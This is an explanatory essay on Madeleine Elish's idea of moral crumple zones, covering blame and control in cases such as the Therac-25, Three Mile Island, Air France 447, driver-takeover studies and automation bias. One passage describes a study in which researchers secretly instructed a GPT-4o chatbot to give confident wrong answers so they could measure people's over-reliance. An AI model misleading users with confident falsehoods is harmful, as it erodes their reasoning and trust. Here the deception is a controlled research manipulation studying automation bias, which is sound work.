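# Moral crumple zones: accountability when humans supervise automated and AI systems

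## What is a moral crumple zone?

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the person operating or watching it may bear the moral and legal responsibility for the failure, despite having had only limited control over what the system did. The term refers to the crumple zones at the front and rear of a modern car, which fold in a collision and absorb the impact to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

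Elish is an anthropologist, and the idea grew out of historical work on aircraft. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, examined how people dealt with liability when autopilot and cruise control were new. They found that responsibility stayed with the human even as automation took over more of the human's work. They thought a legal crisis over driverless cars was unlikely, but they wanted the debate to give more weight to the role of designers and engineers. Elish presented the new term at We Robot, a conference on law and robotics, in April 2016. The announcement of her talk, the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, offered "liability sponges" as another name for people who act as moral crumple zones and listed automated warfare among the cases. The 2019 article leaves out warfare and examines the partial meltdown at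 the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, then turns to self-driving cars.

### Control, blame and liability

Arguments about moral crumple zones easily go wrong because several of the terms sound interchangeable. Suppose one supermarket attendant watches ten self-checkout tills, and software decides when a purchase needs a member of staff. One busy evening, the software fails to ask for an age check, and a fifteen-year-old walks out with a bottle of vodka. The attendant's job description makes her responsible for every sale on those tills.

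*Nominal control* is control that a rule, manual or job description gives someone, whether or not they can exercise it. The attendant has nominal control over every till, since she may stop any of them and refuse any sale. *Effective control* is the ability to change the outcome in practice, and it takes information, time, skill and authority. The attendant had the skill and authority but almost no effective control over that sale, because her screen showed no alert and, with a customer arguing at one till, she had perhaps two seconds to notice a bottle at another.

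*Responsibility* is the least precise of these terms. It can mean that the tills are her job, that she helped to cause the sale, or that she is the right person to criticise for it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes, people often confuse it with liability and then consider only who has to pay. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it can exist without fault. If the law fines a shop for any sale of alcohol to a child, the shop owes the fine however careful its staff were. *Blame* is the moral judgement that someone did wrong and deserves criticism for it, and it doesn't require a court's agreement. The manager who tells the attendant that she should have been watching is blaming her.

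*Accountability* means having to explain and justify what happened to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Suppose a licensing inspector asks why the till let the bottle through. The attendant doesn't know. Someone at the software supplier or the manager who chose the settings might. So the shop can be fined and the attendant blamed without anyone giving the inspector an explanation.

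Engineers would call the attendant a *human in the loop*, a person placed within an automated process to check, approve or override what the machine does. The term doesn't specify how much that person can do. Elish aims much of her criticism at its reassuring suggestion that human judgement will always be there to supplement the automation when needed.

Many of the disputed cases involve cars, which the industry classifies by how much they automate, using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and step in without being prompted. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when the car signals. At level 4, the car drives itself within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and stops safely by itself if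 something goes wrong, so nobody on board needs to be ready to take over. During testing, a level 4 prototype often still carries a paid safety driver, whose work is much like that of a level 2 driver.

### Three things to check

Elish gives a definition in prose and never turns it into a checklist. Her text does contain three claims that a reader can hold against the record of any accident:

- The operator's effective control was limited.
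- Blame concentrated on the operator.
- The system, or the people who made and ran it, came away shielded.

The three claims are inferred from what she wrote; she did not list them herself. Each needs different evidence. Technical records and training files show what the operator could see and do, and how much time there was to act. Headlines, official reports, criminal charges and dismissals show who was blamed. The evidence for shielding is whether an inquiry faulted the design, whether the maker paid or had to change anything, or whether the machine kept its good reputation while the cause was summarized as "human error".

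In the supermarket, the attendant is in a moral crumple zone if the chain disciplines her and keeps the tills as they were. If the chain announces that the software was faulty and sends it back to the supplier, she is not, even if her manager treated her unfairly that evening. A moral crumple zone differs from the ordinary injustice of blaming the wrong employee because it shields the technology. Elish says that the human may come to bear the brunt "accidentally or intentionally", so a case can meet the definition even if nobody planned it.

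All three claims also come in degrees. Elish writes of limited control, not a complete lack of it, and an operator can receive most of the blame without receiving all of it. Many accidents will therefore probably fit the description partly.

She extends the concept beyond operators. When Google first published the accident record of its self-driving test cars, in 2015, it attributed all twelve accidents to human drivers. Her Slate article *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016) pointed out that ten of the twelve were rear-end collisions. Perhaps the cars drove more slowly or cautiously than the drivers behind them expected, in which case those drivers took the blame for a failure in which control was shared. This is a conjecture based on very few accidents, and she allows that such collisions may be common in Palo Alto's stop-and-go traffic. But the example does show that the person who absorbs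 the blame need not work for the company or have agreed to supervise anything.

### The Therac-25: a failure without a crumple zone

Moral crumple zones do not appear in every complex automated system. Elish herself cites the Therac-25 as a counterexample. It was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by the government-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct how the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

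The two accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, are the best understood. On 21 March 1986 the operator there typed "x", for X-rays, where the prescription called for "e", for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within about eight seconds, and the screen showed the correction. But one part of the software had already begun to set the magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds, and it did not register edits made after the first moments of that process. Another part read the correction and moved the machine's accessories into position for electrons. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about a hundred times greater than electron treatment because a metal filter absorbs much of the beam, and the filter was now out of the way. The patient was due to receive 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations put the possible dose at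 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second.

The operator saw the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested, which looked like an underdose. The reading was falsely low because the sensors had saturated. The manual did not explain the code. Therac-25 machines stopped frequently, and a therapist at another clinic reported 40 similar faults on some days. After a minor stop, the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, "P" for proceed. She pressed it, and the machine fired again. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear the patient, who was getting up from the table to get help. An operator involved in one of the six accidents later testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

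Operator error did not become the accepted explanation, even though the operator had made a typing mistake and overridden an unexplained warning while the monitors were not working. Three weeks later she made the same quick correction and a second patient was burned; both men died of their injuries. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and he worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that it required fast typing. On 2 May 1986 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, declared the Therac-25 defective. The *New York Times* ran a story on 21 June with the words "Computer Mistake" in its headline.

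So the operators had very little effective control, yet they did not end up being blamed, and the machine lost its good reputation. AECL did avoid blame for most of a year. In February 1986 it assured a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that a patient's injury could not have been caused by "any malfunction of the Therac-25 or by any operator error". Because AECL denied that there had been an accident, it did not need to blame anyone. Even after the Tyler accidents, its first remedy was a letter telling clinics to remove the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The FDA rejected the letter because it did not describe the defect or the danger, and operators would have been working around a fault that nobody had explained to them.

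Elish contrasts the Therac-25 case with Three Mile Island and Flight 447 to infer when a moral crumple zone is likely to form. One condition is timing. People blame the operator in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, but the Therac-25 injuries emerged slowly, and reporters arrived after months of inquiry. She puts the delay between the first overdose and the publicity at nearly two years. By Leveson and Turner's chronology it was about one year, from 3 June 1985 to the *Times* story. (She also describes the machine as releasing low doses, whereas they document enormous ones.) Her point about timing still holds, because the FDA had made its finding seven weeks before that story appeared.

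Another condition is what the operator could know. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it, and the pilots of Flight 447, in Elish's view, had enough information but were badly placed to act on it. A Therac-25 operator had no way of knowing about an overdose unless the patient complained. Operators seem to be blamed only when they noticed something that they could, on paper, have acted on. The contrast is less clear than Elish suggests, because the Therac-25 operator in Tyler did see an error message, but the message meant nothing to her and the dose reading was misleading.

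Elish also asks whether the machine worked as designed. The Therac-25 did not, and its failure gave people a defect to blame. In her other two cases, she argues, the system performed as designed and the accident happened anyway, so only the human seemed to have failed. Leveson and Turner make this distinction hard to maintain. They place the basic mistake in the design itself, because AECL had given software the safety functions that independent hardware circuits performed on the older Therac-20. The Therac-20 contained the same coding error, but there it blew fuses and hurt nobody. The Tyler operator may have escaped blame because two people in a hospital could reproduce the fault on demand, rather than because the machine had departed from its design.

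A single counterexample that differs from the main cases in all these respects cannot show which matters most. Elish's conditions are best read as reasonable guesses about where to look.

### How it differs from its neighbours

Moral crumple zones and scapegoats both take blame that belongs elsewhere. But scapegoating doesn't require a machine, and somebody usually chooses the scapegoat. Elish wants a term for blame that follows from the way a system is built and certified. Her best example is the American certification of autopilots, which treats an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the handover then goes badly, no certificate covers the failure, and the pilot is the only component left that can have malfunctioned, even if no manager chose to blame the pilot. Being a scapegoat and being a moral crumple zone may feel much the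 same to the person blamed, but they need different remedies, because replacing a dishonest boss doesn't change a certification rule.

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) restates them for machine learning. Under *many hands*, so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. *Bugs* let developers dismiss errors as unavoidable. With the *computer as scapegoat*, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. *Ownership without liability* lets firms keep software as their property without answering for the harm it does. Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example of many hands, because the programmers, managers and executives behind it obscured one another's part. In the supermarket, many hands would mean that the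 supplier, the chain's head office and the store manager each had a small influence on the age check, so the inspector finds nobody to hold responsible. A moral crumple zone may then form, in which the attendant takes the blame that none of them took. Elish says her concept explains how operators come to absorb responsibility once gaps in accountability exist, not why those gaps arise.

Two other terms describe shifting blame onto the machine. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, define agency laundering as the wrong of using a technology or process to take an action and letting it forestall demands for an account of the result. The supermarket chain would launder its agency if it told the inspector only that "the system decides when to check". The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined *moral outsourcing* for the broader habit of handing ethical decisions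 to algorithms and then blaming the technology for harm that its creators or users caused. In both cases the machine takes the blame and certain humans benefit, whereas in a moral crumple zone a particular human takes the blame and the machine keeps its reputation. A company could do both, blaming the algorithm when a customer complains and the attendant when the inspector calls.

### What the idea leaves open

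Elish studies how people perceive fault, mostly in the United States and mostly through news coverage and official reports. Her article doesn't cover legal theories of liability, but she suggests that perceptions may affect the law indirectly. They may influence formal proceedings through those same reports, and people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use the rights they have. This is plausible, but she doesn't test it. She also doesn't count headlines or sample accidents. Her few well-chosen cases can establish that the pattern exists, but they provide little evidence of how common it is.

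Elish accepts that the operators were partly at fault, though people who borrow the term sometimes use it to mean that operators were blameless. She writes that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island led to the accident and made it worse "without a doubt", and that the pilots of Flight 447 should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. She also credits automation with making air travel significantly safer, and finds it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because a machine cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. She objects that "human error" nearly always refers to the operator's error and hardly ever to the designer's.

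The hardest question Elish's definition raises is how much blame the operator deserves. She says that responsibility is *misattributed* to the operator, which presupposes that there is a correct share. The share is easy to judge for an attendant who had two seconds and no alert, but harder for an operator who had some control, used it badly and then took all of the blame. Elish offers no method for working it out.

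## Why can a human supervisor lack real control?

How much blame an operator deserves depends partly on what they could have done. An operator can be trained and awake and still have only nominal control. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation. It is mainly about process plants, where computers controlled the process while operators sat in a control room in case something went wrong.

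### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. The designer automates every task they know how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator, regardless of whether people are good at those tasks. The operator's job is then usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

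Taking over is also harder than running the plant by hand from the start. A handover tends to come when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been monitoring and must act at once lacks that feel and has to decide on very little information.

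A company installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to monitor it. A computer can weigh more variables than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot verify each decision while the plant is running and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times, gives the example of military AI, which can shorten the process of finding and striking a target from hours to minutes or even seconds while a person nominally keeps the final decision.

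Bainbridge based the paper on other people's studies and on plants she knew, not on an experiment of her own. Researchers have since tested parts of her argument, often in cars, where they can put dozens of ordinary drivers through the same failure.

### Lost practice

Bainbridge cited studies of process operators showing that experienced operators make few adjustments when they move a plant from one steady level to another, and the output settles smoothly. Novices overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge added that manual skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when. An expert who has spent long enough monitoring may therefore control the plant like a novice. The expert's clumsy corrections then make the readings harder to interpret, because a swing in the output could come from a fault or from the corrections.

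Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. Operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that they were relying on skills that later recruits would never acquire. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they give operators the least practice. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. According to The Straits Times, aviation has adopted a version of this by encouraging pilots to fly by hand from time to time.

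The studies Bainbridge used for manual skill compare experts with novices rather than following the same operators before and after automation, so they cannot show how quickly skill disappears. Driving research has found a faster effect. In simulator studies summarised by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues in *Automation Aftereffects*, people drove worse, responded later and made more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after a period of automated driving. Longer periods seem to make this worse, though it was unclear how far the finding carries over to real roads. These drivers probably needed time to get back into the task, since people do not lose their driving skill in an afternoon.

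### Watching when nothing happens

Even a skilled operator is of little use after they stop paying attention. Drawing on vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Telling people to concentrate doesn't solve this. Some employers make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

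Automation can hide a failure from even an attentive operator. Suppose a tank starts to leak and an automatic valve lets in more water, so the gauge doesn't move. Once the valve is fully open and can't keep up, the level starts to drop, and the operator first learns of the leak when it is already large. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The Therac-25's false dose reading hid the machine's state more directly, and the pilots of Air France 447 had to work out what their aircraft was doing after the autopilot disconnected.

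Driver assistance can hide a problem without any malfunction. A car cannot warn its driver about an object that its sensors have not detected, so the dashboard looks the same as it would on an empty road. The driver has to notice the object and realise that the sensors have missed it.

### Looking at the obstacle and still hitting it

Researchers at Volvo Cars set up this situation on a test track. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers. Its best-known result concerns the 76 who took part in two of them. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same 76 drives in more detail.

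Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The XC90 appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was simulating the automation. The researchers gave 16 participants written instructions and the other 60 more detailed classroom training. They told everyone to supervise the car continuously, as in normal driving, and to intervene whenever necessary. They explained that the system had limitations, that the driver would need to act in situations such as potholes or objects in the lane, and that the driver could steer or brake at any time. Participants who looked away for too long or too often received reminders to watch the road. Thirty of the 76 participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

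After half an hour an obstacle appeared in the lane, either a garbage bag or a stationary balloon car. It first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, as the XC90 came over a crest. The lead car then hid it again, until swerving out of the lane about three seconds and 60 metres before the obstacle. The XC90 neither braked nor gave a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the obstacle while looking at it. Some never put their hands on the wheel, but requiring drivers to hold it made no difference to the crash rate. Of those who crashed, 95 per cent said they had expected the car to act, and 77 per cent said they had not realised they needed to act or had realised it too late. It is misleading to describe most of these drivers as having "allowed" the car to crash, as the Straits Times column does, because they did not know in time that the decision was theirs.

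Drivers' mistaken expectations cannot fully explain the crashes, because 74 per cent of those who avoided the obstacle had also expected the car to intervene or been unsure whether it would. Attention during the previous half hour seems to have mattered too. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis in which 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the drive, despite the reminders. They also found that only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. But they asked about trust afterwards, and a driver who had just swerved around a garbage bag may have remembered trusting the car less than they really had.

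People may also take more risks on a test track, with a safety driver behind them and a soft obstacle in front, than they would on a motorway. But a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, had similar results. Drivers using hands-off driver assistance made their first manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, than when they drove manually. Victor and colleagues concluded from their test-track study that manufacturers should either design automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakably clear to drivers that they are still driving.

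### Accepting the machine's answer

The Volvo drivers took the car's silence to mean that it had the situation under control. People also accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Researchers call both errors *automation bias*. Shaw and Nave (2026) measured this in people using a chatbot in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces their own reasoning.

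Their participants answered seven questions from a Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each time with a short, confident explanation.

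People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the answers right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8 per cent of the time. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

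Whether the chatbot was right was random, so the drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is good evidence that wrong advice led people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. The 79.8 per cent is harder to interpret. People chose when to ask, and those who asked may have been the ones who would have got the question wrong anyway. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one most likely to occur to them first, so it confirmed a mistake they were already inclined to make. A supervisor might find it easier to reject an error that looks strange.

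The third experiment suggests that lack of effort is part of the problem. Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and gave them immediate feedback on each answer. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. So some people who would normally have followed the chatbot could catch its mistakes. Even then, they followed wrong advice more often than they rejected it, and few supervisors at work learn within seconds whether they were right. Payment and feedback also differ from having to justify a decision to someone, so the experiment does not show whether accountability reduces automation bias.

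Accepting a machine's answers may in turn make supervisors lose skill faster. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on AI-assisted endoscopy as evidence that physicians who repeatedly defer to the software can become worse at diagnosis without it.

### How much road a takeover uses

Even a skilled, alert supervisor who doubts the machine needs time to act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The paper defined take-over time as the time from a warning or a critical event on the road to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The 520 average take-over times from these experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

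A driver who has just pressed a pedal or button may not yet have the car under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* analysed 540 takeovers and found that drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, about seven seconds in total. Five seconds is therefore a reasonable figure for a worked example, since it falls between the average first reaction and full recovery.

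A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 100,000 metres in 3,600 seconds, or about 27.8 metres per second. A five-second takeover uses 5 × 27.8, or about 139 metres, before the driver does anything effective. How much road remains depends on when the warning comes:

| Warning before the obstacle | Distance to the obstacle at the warning | Distance left after a five-second takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 83 m | None; the car arrives two seconds too soon |
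| 7 seconds | 194 m | 56 m |
| 10 seconds | 278 m | 139 m |

The driver then has to stop or steer around the obstacle. A car braking hard on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, needs roughly another 55 metres to stop from 100 km/h. A seven-second warning is barely enough, and a ten-second warning leaves a comfortable margin. These results agree with two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss. According to one, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, ten seconds is adequate.

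At 100 km/h, a driver who is three seconds from a hazard and reacts in the average 2.72 seconds will touch the brake with only about 8 metres left. The Volvo drivers also had about three seconds once the lead car moved aside, although they were travelling more slowly and were supposed to be watching already. A driver using level 2 assistance may get no warning, and then has only the time that remains after noticing the danger.

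No single take-over time applies to every driver, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a later systematic review, found no consensus on a general figure. Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent. Zhang and colleagues report a mean of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones, and the slowest average, 19.79 seconds, came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown. Long times therefore do not prove that drivers were incapable of acting sooner. But averages hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual times could be much longer than the means and describe collisions as outliers in the distribution. Drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first, but a driver on a real road may face only one emergency.

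### Three kinds of failed supervisor

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. In an accident report, "the operator failed to intervene" can describe supervisors in three very different positions.

Some supervisors cannot prevent a bad outcome because information reaches them too late or not at all, or because they lack the means or authority to act. No reasonably skilled and attentive person in their place would have changed the outcome. For example, a driver may need five seconds to respond but get only three seconds' warning. Investigators can test whether a supervisor could have intervened by reconstructing the timeline, or by putting other trained people through the same event and seeing whether any of them succeed.

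Other supervisors could have intervened, but the people who designed the system or organised the work had created conditions that made failure likely and foreseeable. In the Volvo experiment, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle, but 21 did not, even after instructions and reminders. A manufacturer with that result could predict that many of its customers would fail in the same way, even without knowing which ones. A company can create such conditions without meaning to, by giving one person too many screens to watch or by automating a task so well that nobody practises it any more.

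A third group of supervisors knew they should intervene, had the time and the means, and chose not to. The supermarket attendant would belong here if she saw the fifteen-year-old pick up the vodka, knew she could stop the sale, and let him go because she didn't want another argument. Some of Shaw and Nave's participants are harder to place. The effect of payment and feedback suggests that they could have checked the chatbot's answer but didn't make the effort, though a person who never suspects an error hasn't exactly decided to let it pass.

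Whether a supervisor has real control can also depend on the moment being examined. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers holding a phone or another device took about 1.3 seconds longer to take over, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 37 metres. Such a driver may be unable to avoid an obstacle once it appears, but could have put the phone down a minute earlier. Looking away, as Uber's safety driver did before a fatal test crash in 2018, may therefore be a choice that makes later intervention impossible. It may also be what most people do after enough uneventful hours, in which case the employer who designed the job could have expected it.

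## Were the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France 447 in control?

The operators at Three Mile Island had hours to save the reactor, and the pilots of Air France 447 had more than four minutes to save the aircraft. Both crews also made their emergencies worse. Their cases therefore fit the idea of a moral crumple zone less easily than that of a driver who gets three seconds' warning.

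### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, used two separate water circuits. The first carried heat from the uranium core to the second, which made steam for the turbine. If water stops removing heat, the core melts.

Elish takes the sequence of events from histories of the accident. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow in the second circuit. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started within seconds, as designed. But a worker had left valves on the backup line closed after a routine test two days earlier, so the water could not get through. Meanwhile, a relief valve opened to release pressure from the core and jammed open, letting cooling water drain out.

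Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators shut them off because they thought there was too much water in the circuit. No instrument showed them the water level directly, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. The core had too little cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted.

The operators had authority over the pumps and plenty of time, but their information was wrong and nobody had prepared them for it. The *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, by the commission President Carter appointed under John Kemeny, found that equipment failures had helped to prevent operators, engineers and supervisors from recognising the state of the plant, and that their training was deficient. Managers had also contributed by keeping the reactor running for weeks while the clogged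 pipe caused trouble, and by telling workers to take shortcuts when testing the valves to save time and money.

Most early accounts focused on the operators. Kemeny recalled in a 1980 article for MIT Technology Review that when the commission first met, four weeks after the accident, everyone was calling it "a very simple case of operator error". A front-page *Los Angeles Times* headline on 11 April had read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story on a later official report opened with operators turning a minor accident into a major one and mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often poorly designed.

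Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, put only part of the blame on its operators. Time's *Human error is to blame*, an article about findings by the regulator's staff that summer, described a film the company was showing to visitors. The film attributed the accident to a combination of equipment failures, "ambiguous instruments" and operator failures, an explanation the magazine called glib. The company had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, since an employer that blames its operators invites questions about who trained them.

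The Kemeny Commission reported in October. Its first finding was that the accident resulted from "human, institutional, and mechanical failures", and Physics Today reported that the commission did not consider the operators entirely to blame. Elish draws attention to a sentence near the start of the report, where the commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. A reader could easily take "human failures" to mean those of the people in the control room. One commissioner, Thomas Pigford, objected in his *Supplemental View* that the report's emphasis on people had obscured the fact that the safety equipment worked.

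Three Mile Island therefore fits the definition of a moral crumple zone only in part. Bad information was the main limit on the operators' effective control, although they could have left the pumps running. Blame fell mostly on them for the first few months, then spread to managers, trainers and regulators. The claim that the technology escaped blame has the least support. The commissioners praised the equipment, but they also called for better-designed operator controls, and the accident changed the course of the American nuclear industry.

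The older account persisted. In a 1999 television documentary, the journalist Mike Gray said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened, and that the designers had thought of everything except that. His remark is usually heard as criticism of the operators, but the designers also made a mistake if they gave people in a control room switches for the emergency pumps and did not consider that those people might use them.

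### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The A330 is fly-by-wire, meaning the pilot moves a small side-stick and computers move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In the mode Airbus calls Normal Law, the computers override any command that would take the aircraft beyond safe limits, so a pilot cannot stall it by pulling the stick too far back. If the computers lose data they need, they switch to Alternate Law, which lacks that protection.

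An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep and the wings lose lift. Pilots learn early to recover by lowering the nose, although it may feel wrong to point a falling aircraft downwards.

France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from recorders that had spent 23 months on the ocean floor. According to its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the emergency, leaving two co-pilots in charge. The co-pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. His colleague was 37 and had 4,479. Then ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed.

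| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The pilot in the right-hand seat takes the controls and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 0:11 | His colleague says that they have lost the speeds, and mentions Alternate Law. He then tells him several times to descend. |
| 0:31 | The airspeed display on the left works again. |
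| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects maximum thrust and pulls the nose up again. |
| 1:32 | The pilot on the left takes control. The other takes it back almost at once, without saying so. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. Seconds later the stall warning stops, with the aircraft at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet per minute. |
| About 2:10 | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
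| 4:23 | The recordings end as the aircraft reaches the sea. |

The cockpit instruments did not make the problem easy to recognise. The pilots got no explicit message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand display for up to 61. The bars that guide the pilot's steering disappeared and came back several times. No display showed the angle of attack, which would have directly indicated that the aircraft was stalling.

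The stall warning became misleading in the later stages. It depended on the measured angle of attack, which the computers treated as invalid whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. When the pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the readings became valid and the warning returned. Anyone judging by the sound would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. But this design cannot explain how the stall began, because the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds and neither pilot had mentioned it.

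Each pilot also had trouble knowing what the other was doing. An Airbus side-stick gives a pilot no feedback about the other stick's movements. The pilot on the left could see that the aircraft was climbing, and said so, but he could not feel his colleague pulling back. Elish describes one pilot pushing forward while the other pulled, neither aware of it. According to the BEA's timeline, the first struggle for control came after the stall warning had been sounding for three-quarters of a minute. The side-sticks probably did more to hinder the recovery than to cause the stall, although linked controls might have alerted the pilot on the left sooner.

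### What the investigators found and what the headlines reported

The BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame or liability. It summarised the accident as a sequence of six events. The first was the loss of reliable airspeed readings, and the other five were things the crew did or failed to do. They made unsuitable control inputs, did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, noticed too late that they had left their flight path, did not recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall, and never diagnosed the stall.

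The BEA then explained why trained pilots might behave like this. Aircraft makers and regulators had assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then work out which procedure to use. But the pilots of Flight 447 were completely surprised. They lost control of the flight path, which made the situation harder to understand, so they could not identify the right procedure. They had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator the previous season, but had not been trained to handle it, or to fly by hand, at high altitude. The BEA concluded that neither the stall warning's design nor airlines' pilot training could be relied on to produce the right response, and it made 41 safety recommendations.

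CNN's headline on the BEA's final report was "Final Air France crash report says pilots failed to react swiftly". The story mentioned the ice, but readers learned only in the second half that Airbus knew the probes could ice up and had begun to replace them. The trade publication AIN used a neutral headline, *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), and began its list of causes with the blocked probes. Two articles cannot show how most of the press behaved, but they suggest that a reporter could make the pilots look mainly responsible without inventing anything, since five of the six events in the BEA's own summary concerned them.

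### Could the pilots have recovered?

There is a strong case that these pilots had some control. They were more than 35,000 feet above the sea when the continuous stall warning began. The engines and control surfaces responded normally throughout, and all the airspeed displays were working again about a minute after they failed. The BEA judged that the pilot on the left was calling out corrections that were imprecise but enough to manage the situation in the short term. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise without crashing.

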